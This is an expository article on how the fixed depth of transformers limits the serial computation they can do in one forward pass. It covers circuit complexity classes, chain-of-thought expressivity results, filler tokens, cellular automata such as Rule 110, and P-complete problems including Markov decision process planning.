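# Problems that fixed-depth networks cannot answer without serial computation

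## Depth, width and written steps in a transformer

Nearly every large language model in use today, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, is a transformer, a type of neural network. A transformer produces text one small piece at a time and uses the same number of layers for each piece, however hard the question is. Some questions seem to require a long chain of steps, such as which of three cups hides a coin after forty swaps, or what a program prints after a thousand turns of a loop. Depth is the number of operations in the longest chain where each operation needs the result of the one before. Width is the amount of work done in parallel at one level of depth. A transformer has a large width and a fixed, fairly small depth, so it may be unable to answer some questions unless it writes out intermediate steps.

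### From a prompt to one token

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network's input layer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position in the text. These vectors then pass through the layers in a fixed order. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of what these networks can compute, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) treat the number of layers as a constant. The designers choose this number, and it does not depend on the prompt.

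Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ for every position i. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, divided by the square root of the dimension of the key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one, and position i receives the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. In language models, a mask removes the scores of later positions, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one new token. The whole run from input to output token is called a forward pass.

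Doubling the length of the prompt gives every layer twice as many positions to process and roughly four times as many attention scores to compute. All of this extra work can run in parallel, and the number of layers stays the same. The serial depth does grow slightly, because a sum over T positions takes log₂T rounds if each operation adds only two numbers. A prompt of a million tokens therefore needs only about ten more rounds per sum than a prompt of a thousand. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate that the longest chain of serial operations in one pass grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers and D is the length of the vectors.

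When a transformer writes a token, it appends the token to the text and runs the whole network again on the longer text. A result from the last layer of one pass is then available to the first layer of the next, if the token records it. In a standard transformer this is the only route from a late layer back to an early one, and with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one token can carry at most about 17 bits. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, consists of intermediate tokens that a model writes and then reads back before it answers. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the depth of the network limits the number of dependent steps without such tokens, and writing T of them raises the possible number to T. Unlike the number of layers, T can grow with the problem.

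Other designs allow long serial computation without producing anything a person can read. A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next. Some experimental models feed the last layer's vector back in as input without turning it into a word, and a model could also keep such vectors from one query to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term "opaque serial depth" for the longest chain of computation between readable outputs.

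### The product of eight permutations

Applying permutations in sequence shows what it means for work to be serial, and when it only looks serial. A permutation rearranges a fixed set of objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives an example with five objects, ABCDE. The permutation 42315 moves the first object to the fourth place and the fourth to the first, and leaves the others where they are, which gives DBCAE. The permutation 12534 then moves the object in third place to the fifth, the fourth to the third and the fifth to the fourth, which gives DBAEC. A single permutation, 32514, has the same effect as those two in sequence and is called their product.

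The obvious way to compute the product of eight permutations, p₁ to p₈, is to go from left to right, multiplying p₁ by p₂, then the result by p₃, and so on. This takes seven multiplications, and each one after the first can't start until the previous one has finished, so extra processors would stand idle.

But permutations are associative, meaning that (ab)c equals a(bc). The order of the factors matters and the grouping does not. So a machine with enough width can work as a tree:

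- Round one computes p₁p₂, p₃p₄, p₅p₆ and p₇p₈, all at the same time.
- Round two multiplies the neighbouring pairs, which gives p₁p₂p₃p₄ and p₅p₆p₇p₈.
- Round three multiplies those two.

The total is still seven multiplications, but the longest chain of dependent steps is now three. With 1,024 permutations, the left-to-right method needs 1,023 dependent steps and the tree needs ten. A transformer can compute the tree through attention, with each layer fetching a block from further back. After one layer the vector at position eight holds p₇p₈, after two it holds the product of the last four permutations, and after three it holds the product of all eight. Li, Guo and Andreas found tree-like methods in networks they had trained on the task, and no sign of left-to-right simulation across the layers.

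The tree depends on the partial products being small. The product of any number of permutations of five objects is one of only 120 permutations, so a short vector can hold it. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version for any process that moves among a finite set of states. A transformer can simulate T steps of such a process with depth proportional to log T, but the width of the feed-forward part grows with the square of the number of states. That width is manageable for 120 states, but a computer program with a thousand bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and the general construction would be far too wide to build.

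A lookup table listing the answer to every possible sequence would also avoid the chain, but for eight permutations of five objects it would need 120⁸ entries, about 4.3 × 10¹⁶. Statements about depth therefore mean little without a limit on size. The usual limit is polynomial growth, meaning that size may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

Keeping track of a changing state in this way matters beyond puzzles. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives following the characters in a story, analysing chess moves and executing code as examples of abilities that depend on it. *Tasklets* (2026), a set of small tests for comparing network architectures, includes the permutation problem. Each token stands for one of the 60 even permutations of five positions, and the network has to return the running product.

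### Circuits and complexity classes

Theorists compare problems by depth using Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of gates. Each gate applies a simple operation such as AND, OR or NOT to the bits on its incoming wires, and a final gate outputs the answer. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from any input to the final gate. With one processor per gate, the depth is the time the computation takes.

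A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Normally, one simple procedure generates them all. Complexity classes group problems by how the circuits' size and depth grow with n. The first three classes in the table also require polynomial size. The addition, multiplication and formula evaluation examples come from *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024). The example for P is one of the tasks on which Li, Liu and colleagues tested small transformers.

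| Class | What it contains | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Problems for circuits of constant depth, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two whole numbers |
| TC0 | The same, with majority gates as well, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two whole numbers |
| NC1 | Problems for circuits of gates with at most two inputs, whose depth grows with log n | Finding whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is true |
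| P | Problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time | Squaring a number n times in a row, keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number |
| P-complete | The hardest problems in P: a shallow circuit family for one would give shallow circuits for all of P | Finding the output of a circuit from its description and its inputs |

Each class from AC0 to P contains the one before it. TC0 is known to be larger than AC0, since no AC0 circuit family can compute majority. But nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1 or even, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, that it is smaller than P. Most researchers believe that these classes differ, and results about what shallow circuits cannot do usually rest on that belief. This matters for transformers because a single forward pass stays within TC0, as Chiang and others have proved under various assumptions about attention and numerical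 precision.

The permutation problem for three objects is in TC0, so constant depth is enough to track the coin under three cups through any number of swaps. For five objects the problem is NC1-complete, so if it were in TC0, all of NC1 would be too. A problem is "inherently serial" if no circuits of constant depth and polynomial size solve it on every input. The term covers both the five-object product, which the tree computes in only log n rounds, and P-complete problems, which seem to need far longer chains.

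Problems such as satisfiability are hard in a different way from serial problems. Satisfiability asks for true-or-false settings that make a given logical formula true. It is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no one knows a fast method for all instances. A shallow circuit could in principle test all the settings at once, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The obstacle is the amount of work, and as far as anyone knows, a deeper circuit of modest size would not overcome it.

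These labels all describe the worst case. A family of circuits solves a problem only if it gives the right answer on every input of every length. Average-case results concern the share of inputs, drawn in some stated way, on which a method succeeds, and that share can be very high for a problem that is hard in the worst case. For example, deciding whether a sequence of permutations of five objects returns them to their original order is NC1-complete. If the permutations are drawn at random, always answering "no" is right in 119 cases out of 120, or 99.2%.

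A task's ceiling is the best accuracy that any constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can reach on it, and it depends heavily on how the question is worded. If the question asks for the final order itself, a fixed guess is right one time in 120. A constant-depth computation can find whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which raises the chance to one in 60. For the yes-or-no version, the ceiling is at least 99.2%, so a high score there would be almost no evidence of serial work.

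### Work done in training and work done while answering

A system can also avoid a long computation at answer time by doing the slow part once, in training, and storing the result in weights that answer new cases quickly. This is called amortisation. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes models that learn to predict the solutions to a whole family of similar optimisation problems. In one example, which uses a network trained on images of handwritten digits, the learned part produced solutions for a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds. Solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Amos adds that a model that predicts the whole solution without consulting the original problem's objective tends to do best when solutions are predictable and fairly small and the range of problems is not too wide.

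A system that uses runtime search generates and compares candidate answers while it is answering the question. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, the strongest chess engines combine a trained network, which judges positions quickly, with a search through possible moves to decide among them. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports that looking ahead by even one move gave better play than having a network name a move directly.

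Neither amortisation nor runtime search maps neatly onto depth. Amortisation does not change the number of layers, so it cannot add dependent steps to a forward pass, but it helps when training finds regularities that make the long chain of steps unnecessary. Runtime search may add width or depth. Drawing a hundred independent answers and keeping the best mostly adds width, while a search in which each move depends on the result of the last adds serial depth.

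### Whether weights exist, whether training finds them, and which inputs turn up

Three questions about a task are easy to run together, and evidence on one often says little about the others.

Expressivity concerns whether any setting of a network's weights solves the task, and proofs about circuits bear on it directly. If no such setting exists, no amount of data will help. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) call expressivity a prerequisite for successful training, but their survey does not cover training itself.

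Learnability concerns whether training finds those weights. Liu and colleagues show that a single transformer layer can compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Strobl and colleagues nonetheless cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. In later experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, one layer was enough when trained on large amounts of synthetic data. Because suitable weights exist, the early failures were poor evidence of a formal limit. Successful training can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training led shallow networks to shortcut solutions for many state-tracking problems, but these solutions often failed on sequences longer than those in training.

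The inputs that people actually pose may not be the hard ones. A proof that a routing problem is NP-hard concerns all possible maps, but a delivery firm works in one city with much the same streets every day. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking worst-case theory to the behaviour of real trained models a central challenge for their field. Determining whether a given task is hard in practice requires measurements on the inputs that occur and an estimate of the accuracy a shallow method would reach on them.

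## What has been proved about a single pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that every transformer with a fixed number of layers computes the same answers as some family of TC0 circuits, which have constant depth and polynomial size. The proof assumes that each vector holds a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. This is a reasonable limit because a vector needs about log n bits just to record its own position, and a limit of this size prevents the network from packing the whole prompt into one vector.

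### A layer as a stack of lookup tables

The proof replaces each part of the network with a piece of circuit and counts the depth. Its main tool is the lookup table. A function of c·log n bits, for some constant c, has only n^c possible inputs. A circuit can have one AND gate for each input, which outputs 1 on that input alone, and one OR gate for each bit of the output. Counting the layer of negations at the bottom, this circuit has depth three, whatever the function is. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens and c = 2, the input has 20 bits and the table has n² entries, about a million, which is large but polynomial in n.

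One table of depth three turns each token and its position into a vector. Each layer then needs five pieces:

- A table computes the score of position j for position i from their two vectors. The circuit does this for all pairs at once, at depth three.
- A sum over all n scores gives the total by which attention divides. No table can do this, because the n scores together have far too many bits, but majority gates can add n numbers in some constant depth s.
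- A table divides each score by the total and multiplies the result by the vector at position j, at depth three.
- A second sum, again of depth s, adds up the n weighted vectors.
- A table computes the feed-forward part, at depth three.

A layer therefore adds 9 + 2s to the circuit's depth, and a network of L layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L. For 100 layers that is 903 + 200s. The length of the prompt does not appear in the formula, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper. The depth stays fixed because a majority gate reads all its inputs at once, whereas two-input gates would need log n rounds for each sum. The tables can hold any function, so the result holds for every setting of the weights, however the network is trained.

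Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a simple procedure with very little memory can print the circuit for any n. Without that condition, the circuits would not be comparable to ordinary algorithms, because each one could have the right answers for its input length built in. They speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. State-space models, which pass a running state from token to token but still train in parallel, are consistent with this so far. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof that the common versions also stay within TC0 at logarithmic precision.

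### How much precision matters

The lookup tables work only because the vectors are short, since a table for an n-bit vector would need 2ⁿ entries. This left open whether a transformer with more precise numbers could compute functions outside TC0. Chiang answered most of that question by replacing the tables with circuits that do the arithmetic directly. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can add, multiply and divide numbers of polynomially many bits, and can approximate the exponential in softmax with the first terms of its series. The hard step is adding n floating-point numbers of very different sizes. Chiang's circuit groups numbers of similar size into blocks, adds each block exactly, and then uses only the two largest blocks to round the total correctly.

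Real hardware uses 16 or 32 bits for each number, however long the prompt is. Li, Liu and colleagues proved that transformers with a constant number of bits per number stay within AC0, a circuit class without majority gates.

| Precision | How the network adds n numbers | Class | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number of bits | Rounds after every addition | AC0 | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| Proportional to log n | Drops terms too small to register | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
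| Polynomial in n | Adds exactly, then rounds once | TC0 | Chiang |
| Exact fractions, with attention split equally among the top-scoring positions | Adds exactly | TC0 | Chiang |

The last row assumes a network without layer normalisation, the step that rescales vectors between layers. The first two rows differ partly because of rounding. Whether a model of a transformer can count a majority depends on how it handles small errors in a long sum, and theorists disagree about which way of handling them is most realistic.

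### What rests on an unproved conjecture

None of these containments depends on a conjecture, but using them to show that a single pass cannot solve formula evaluation or the five-object product does. Both problems are NC1-complete, so a single pass cannot solve them on every input unless TC0 equals NC1, which most theorists doubt but nobody has ruled out.

Other exclusions rest on weaker assumptions. Horn-clause satisfiability, a P-complete problem on Merrill and Sabharwal's list, asks whether a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is consistent with given facts and prohibitions. A single pass cannot solve it unless TC0 equals P. A single pass cannot solve satisfiability in general unless TC0 equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Because TC0 lies inside NC1, NC1 inside P and P inside NP, assuming that TC0 differs from P is safer than assuming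 that it differs from NC1, and assuming that it differs from NP is safer still. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the five-object product would no longer be excluded, but Horn-clause satisfiability still could be.

At least one problem, computing the permanent, has been ruled out without assuming a conjecture. The permanent of a square table of numbers is calculated like the determinant, except that every product is added. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Allender proved in 1999 that circuits in the most strictly uniform version of TC0 cannot compute it. Chiang's theorem places transformers in that same version, so no fixed-depth transformer with polynomial precision can compute the permanent. But the permanent is thought to be far harder than anything in P, so this result does little to show where the limit lies for problems that merely need many steps.

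These exclusions are all worst-case results and apply only when n is large enough. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) covers how well a shallow circuit can score on average.

### Parity, and the limits of attention

Negative results about AC0 are much firmer. In 1984 Furst and colleagues proved that no AC0 circuit family computes parity. Together with the theorem of Li, Liu and colleagues, this proves, without relying on any conjecture, that a fixed-depth transformer with constant precision cannot compute the parity of arbitrarily long strings.

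Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, had already proved by a direct argument that transformers with "hard" attention, in which each head copies from the single position with the highest score, cannot compute parity. For any fixed share of the input below 100%, say 99%, Hahn showed that if the input is long enough, one can set the other 1% of the bits so that the output depends on at most a fixed number of the bits left free. The proof goes layer by layer, fixing bits that earn high scores from many heads at once, so that each head can look at only a few free bits. Flipping one of the free bits that don't affect the output still changes the parity, so the network must be wrong on some strings. The same argument works for checking that brackets match, but not for checking that a string contains only ones, because a single zero settles the answer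 and one head can look for it.

Hahn proved a weaker result for transformers that use softmax, as trained transformers do, which spreads attention over all positions. Changing one symbol in a string of n symbols moves the final vector by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, so the network's probabilities for odd and even strings get closer as the strings get longer. But Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. The difference between its outputs for odd and even strings can be tiny and still have the right sign, and layer normalisation can enlarge it until the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Hahn's result for softmax therefore limits how confident a network can be without such rescaling, but does not rule out perfect accuracy.

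Hahn stopped there, explaining that proving softmax transformers cannot evaluate true-or-false formulas perfectly would separate NC1 from a version of TC0 with linear-size circuits, which is a long-open problem. Any general impossibility proof for these networks seems to face the same obstacle.

### Two facts in one layer

One way around this barrier is to count bits of communication. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider prompts made of two lists and a question. The first list gives each person's mother ("the mother of John is Helen"), the second gives each mother's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), and the question asks for the profession of John's mother. If the first list is a function g and the second a function f, the answer is f(g(x)), where x is John.

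According to the theorem, a single layer cannot answer every such question correctly if H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n, where n is the number of entries in each list, H is the number of attention heads in the layer, d is the length of the vector each head produces, and p is the number of bits of precision in each number.

In the proof, Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows x and has to announce f(g(x)). Faye and Grace may also know x and may send messages to Xavier, but they may not talk to each other. Grace's messages can be any length, since she can tell Xavier g(x) directly. Faye doesn't know g(x), so she doesn't know which value of f Xavier needs. There are nⁿ possible functions f on n elements, so a complete description of f takes n log n bits. If Faye sends fewer, two different functions must produce the same message, and Xavier will give the wrong answer for at least one of them when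 g(x) is an input on which they differ.

A layer of attention has the same structure. At John's position, the output of one head is a weighted sum of value vectors divided by the sum of the weights. Both sums split into parts from Faye's, Grace's and Xavier's tokens. Faye's part consists of a vector of d numbers and one more number, which take (d + 1)p bits for one head and H(d + 1)p bits for H heads. If the layer could always answer correctly with fewer than n log n of these bits, the three people could simulate it with Faye sending fewer bits than the proved minimum.

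The error rate also has a lower bound. Over random functions and questions, the layer is wrong with probability at least R/(3n log n), where R is the shortfall, n log n − H(d + 1)p. For a small layer with 8 heads, vectors of length 64 and 16-bit numbers, Faye's share is 8,320 bits. Two lists of 1,000 entries need about 9,966 bits, so the layer must be wrong at least 5.5% of the time. The bound never exceeds one in three, even for a layer that passes on almost nothing, so the true error may be much higher.

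With two layers, John's position can hold "Helen" after the first layer and look up Helen's profession in the second. The theorem is therefore about how many lookups one layer can do in sequence.

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the idea to any constant number of layers. Their task chains L functions. Each function after the first takes the previous result and an extra argument, and all the extra arguments come at the end of the prompt. The functions come earlier, so their positions cannot attend to the extra arguments or usefully combine the functions in advance, and the last position has to fetch one result at a time.

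The theorem states that a transformer with L layers fails at this task whenever Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a network whose size grows only as a power of log n succeeds. A one-layer transformer also succeeds if it writes L intermediate steps. Neither the gap between L and L + 1 layers nor the gain from written steps depends on an unproved conjecture. The exponent is small (1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two), so the bound is restrictive only for enormously long prompts.

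Chen and colleagues get past Hahn's barrier by using the fact that earlier positions cannot see later ones. For transformers without that restriction, the same kind of bound would imply a breakthrough in circuit theory. Such networks also do far better on this task, needing only about log L layers. Much of the difficulty here therefore comes from the restriction on looking ahead, and not only from the number of layers.

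### Shortcuts and logarithmic depth

A long chain of steps does not always need a deep network. Liu and colleagues give a general log-depth construction for processes with a finite set of states, and some of these processes need only constant depth. Chiang, drawing on earlier work in circuit theory, notes that every yes-or-no question about a string that a finite-state machine can answer in one reading is either in ACC0 or NC1-complete. ACC0 is AC0 with additional gates that count modulo a fixed number. Fixed-depth transformers with idealised attention and suitable position vectors can answer all of these questions that are in ACC0, but none that are NC1-complete unless TC0 equals NC1.

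Tracking a coin under three cups is in ACC0. Every rearrangement of three cups is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, either alone or combined with one fixed swap. Moving a swap past a rotation reverses the direction of the rotation. The total rotation is therefore the sum of the rotations modulo 3, with a minus sign on each rotation that follows an odd number of swaps. One layer can find, for all positions at once, whether the number of earlier swaps is odd, and a second can add up the signed rotations. The number of layers doesn't depend on the number of moves. For five objects no such decomposition exists, because the group of 60 even permutations does not break down into simpler groups.

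Transformers can solve many more problems if their depth may grow with log n. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, compared transformers with a standard model of distributed computing, in which many machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds. They proved that a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any R-round procedure in this model, and that the machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers.

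This lets results about distributed computing carry over to transformers. A transformer with depth proportional to log D can find which points in a network are connected, where D is the most links needed to get from one point to any other point connected to it. That depth seems close to the smallest possible, but the evidence is again a conjecture, namely that machines in this model need about log N rounds to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2.

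Sanford and colleagues also studied a task in which the network finds the previous occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this jump k times. Depth proportional to log k is necessary and sufficient for a network of modest size, because each layer can double the length of a jump, as in the tree for multiplying permutations. The transformers they trained needed the predicted depth and learned a similar method.

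Doubling works because every position can compute its own jumps independently. In Chen and colleagues' task, each function needs an argument that comes at the end of the prompt, so the same chain needs a layer for every link. The number of dependent steps in the obvious method is therefore a poor guide to the depth a problem requires. The required depth depends on whether groups of steps can be combined separately, and whether the information needed to combine them is available at that point.

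These results also require the vectors to be much shorter than the prompt. A vector as long as the prompt could hold the whole prompt, and a feed-forward part of unlimited size could then compute any answer in a single layer.

### What written steps add

Written reasoning removes the fixed limit on depth, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely how much each additional token is worth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give these results for an input of n tokens:

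| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can then do |
|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing new that anyone has identified; the problems stay within those solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Follow any process with a finite set of states, including the five-object product |
| About n² | Find whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial number | Solve exactly the problems in P |

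A general rule underlies the table. A transformer that writes t tokens can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each new token records the machine's state and what it has just written. Reading the tape is the difficult part, because the network has to search its earlier tokens for the last visit to a cell to find that cell's current symbol.

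Attention finds positions by counting, but it computes averages, so the number 6 appears as 6/10 at the tenth token and as 6/12 at the twelfth. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation. At token i, the network computes 1/i alongside the average x/i and places x/i, 1/i, −x/i and −1/i in a vector. Rescaling the vector to length one cancels the factor 1/i, so two rescaled vectors are identical if and only if the original numbers are equal. The construction needs a slightly unusual form of layer normalisation and attention that looks only at strictly earlier tokens, so the proof covers a close variant of the transformers in use.

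Li, Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using circuits. With constant precision and vectors whose length grows only with log n, a transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The idea is that each token records the value of one gate, which the network computes by looking back at the earlier tokens that hold the gate's inputs. In their model, a transformer that writes only about log n tokens still cannot compute anything outside AC0. According to *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), transformers of only four or five layers can write out solutions to mathematical problems that fixed-depth networks probably cannot answer directly.

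Until recently, it was not known whether more tokens always help. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that they do, for budgets of at least n tokens. Raising the budget from r to r^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, lets a transformer solve problems that it could not solve before, so it can solve more problems with n^1.01 tokens than with n. The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, a classical result that an ordinary computer can solve more problems when given enough extra time. A transformer can carry out r steps of computation in r tokens, but by the bound they use, an ordinary computer may need up to about r³ steps to imitate r tokens. This increase enters the argument twice, so the argument alone would separate only r from r⁹. Le and colleagues narrow the gap to r versus r^(1+ε) by padding inputs with meaningless symbols.

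The same theorem implies, without any unproved conjecture, that some problems in P cannot be solved by any fixed-size transformer in a single pass. Such a transformer does roughly n² operations on n tokens, but some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in about n³ steps cannot be solved in anything close to n². This argument depends on the total amount of work, so it does not show that any particular problem needs depth.

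The timing of the written steps can also matter. Zubić and colleagues proved that a state-space model with L layers can chain L + 3 functions only if its state grows with the size of the functions. The proof still applies when the model writes its steps after the input, because anything its state did not keep is lost by then, but not when it writes them while the input is still arriving. Timing matters less for transformers, because attention can go back to any earlier token.

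### Tokens that carry no information

A model can also write a row of dots before it answers. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman called this "hidden computation" in the subtitle of *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). Dots can increase what a fixed-depth network computes by adding width rather than depth.

Suppose a prompt has three lists of 100 numbers and asks whether one number from each list can add up to zero. There are 10,000 pairs from the first two lists. If the model writes 10,000 dots, each dot's position can stand for one pair. In the first layer, two attention heads at each dot fetch the pair's numbers, and the feed-forward part adds them. In the second layer, attention at each dot checks whether the third list contains the number that would bring the total to zero. In the third layer, the last position checks whether any dot found a match. All the dots are processed at the same time, and three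 layers are enough however long the lists are.

Each dot is the same symbol whatever the network has computed, so the dots cannot carry results from the last layer back to the first for another step. Since the dots are known in advance, one forward pass can process them all together with the prompt, as if the prompt were longer. A network given a polynomial number of dots therefore stays inside TC0. If TC0 differs from NC1, such a network cannot use the dots to multiply arbitrarily long sequences of permutations of five objects, though it could do so by writing the running product after each permutation.

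The distinction holds only while the dots are fixed. If the model chooses among several symbols, or chooses when to stop, the choice can carry a few bits from the last layer to the first, and the tokens are then written reasoning in a form that people can't read.

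## Questions that seem answerable only by step-by-step simulation

Some questions are about the state a process will reach after a given number of steps, such as where colliding balls will be in an hour or what a program will hold in memory after a million instructions. A tree of partial results answers such questions quickly only if the process has few possible states. When there are a vast number of states, running the process step by step may seem to be the only method.

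### Wolfram's cellular automata

Wolfram (2002), in *A New Kind of Science*, called this property computational irreducibility. Stephen Wolfram is a physicist and the founder of a software company, and many of his examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all change together at every step. The new value of a cell depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight bits define a rule, and there are 256 rules. *OCA:Rule 110* gives the bits for the best-known one, which spell 110 in binary:

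| Cell with its two neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, Rule 110 gives these rows:

```
step 0          1
step 1         11
step 2        111
step 3       1101
step 4      11111
step 5     110001
step 6    1110011
step 7   11010111
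```

At step 2, the middle 1 has a 1 on each side, so it becomes 0 at step 3. The pattern grows by one cell to the left at every step, but its interior is much harder to predict.

Rule 90, by contrast, can be predicted without simulating every step. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. After two steps, it depends in the same way on the two cells two places away, and after four steps, on the two cells four places away. This pattern holds for every power of two, so a prediction can jump ahead by any power of two. A thousand steps take six jumps, because 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. Wolfram calls such systems computationally reducible and compares them to an idealised planet whose position at any time can be calculated from a formula.

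According to Wolfram, the only way to predict an irreducible system is to go through almost as many computational steps as the system itself. This differs from chaos, where predictions fail because nobody knows the starting conditions exactly. An irreducible system is slow to predict even for someone who knows its rule and starting state exactly.

Wolfram's main argument relies on universal systems, which can run any program if they start in the right state. A universal system can emulate any device built to outrun it, so a device that always outran the system would also have to outrun itself. But emulation takes extra steps. Suppose a device predicts 1,000 steps of Rule 110 in 100 steps of its own, and Rule 110 needs 50 steps to emulate each step of the device. Emulating the prediction then takes 5,000 steps, so there is no contradiction. The argument can therefore rule out only speed-ups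 larger than the slowdown from emulation, and only for a device that works from every starting state.

### The precise version: P-completeness

Complexity theory expresses the idea of "no shortcut" in terms of parallel computation. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in at most some fixed power of log n rounds. It includes TC0, NC1 and the problem of predicting the outcomes of Rule 90. Wolfram strongly suspects that predicting the outcomes of Rules 30 and 110 lies outside NC, but says there is no known way to prove it. Theorists can prove that a problem is P-complete, which means it is outside NC unless NC contains every problem in P.

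The standard P-complete problem is the circuit value problem, which is to compute a circuit's output from its wiring and input bits. It is as hard as any problem in P because a computer's run can be written as a grid with one row for each time step, where the same small circuit computes each entry from a few entries in the row above. Together these small circuits form one large circuit for the whole run, and many processors can write it down quickly because the pieces repeat. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore speed up every polynomial-time computation.

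A circuit can contain a long chain of gates and still be easy. Suppose each gate takes the previous gate's output and one known input bit. Once that bit is filled in, the gate can only keep the value it receives, flip it, or replace it with a constant. These operations can be grouped in any way, so a tree can combine them as it does a product of permutations. The hard circuits are those in which many intermediate values are needed at once.

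Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. Matthew Cook had already proved that the rule is universal, but his method of emulating an ordinary computer was exponentially slow. Answering a question about a short program would have meant predicting an exponentially long run of Rule 110, so a fast predictor for Rule 110 would not have helped. Neary (2008) attributes the advance to cutting one stage of the emulation from exponential to polynomial time.

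Proving that predicting an automaton is P-complete doesn't require proving that the automaton is universal. Wolfram cites Cristopher Moore's proof that prediction is P-complete for a three-dimensional automaton in which each cell takes the majority value among itself and its six neighbours, although nobody had shown that this automaton is universal.

Predicting a physical system can be as hard as evaluating a circuit. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer made of billiard balls, in which a ball on a certain path stands for 1 and an empty path for 0. When two balls meet, they knock each other onto new paths that neither would take alone, so a ball on one of those paths means that both inputs were 1, and the collision acts as an AND gate. Walls steer the balls from one collision to the next, and a large enough table can carry out any computation. A method that predicts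 every arrangement of balls and walls must therefore also be able to evaluate circuits. This does not imply that a typical box of gas is hard to predict, because almost no arrangement of gas molecules is a circuit.

### Planning when actions have uncertain results

A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning. It has states, actions to choose from in each state, a probability for each possible next state, and a reward for each move. A policy says which action to take in each state, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is P-complete whether the planner has a fixed number of steps, discounts future rewards, or maximises the long-run average.

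They also proved that all three versions have very fast parallel solutions when each action has only one possible result. These solutions use the doubling trick again. Given a table of the best total reward for getting from each state to every other in h moves, a planner can find the best route of 2h moves by trying every halfway state. With 100 states, each round tries 100 halfway states for each of 10,000 pairs, or a million combinations, and ten rounds give the best plan of 1,024 moves.

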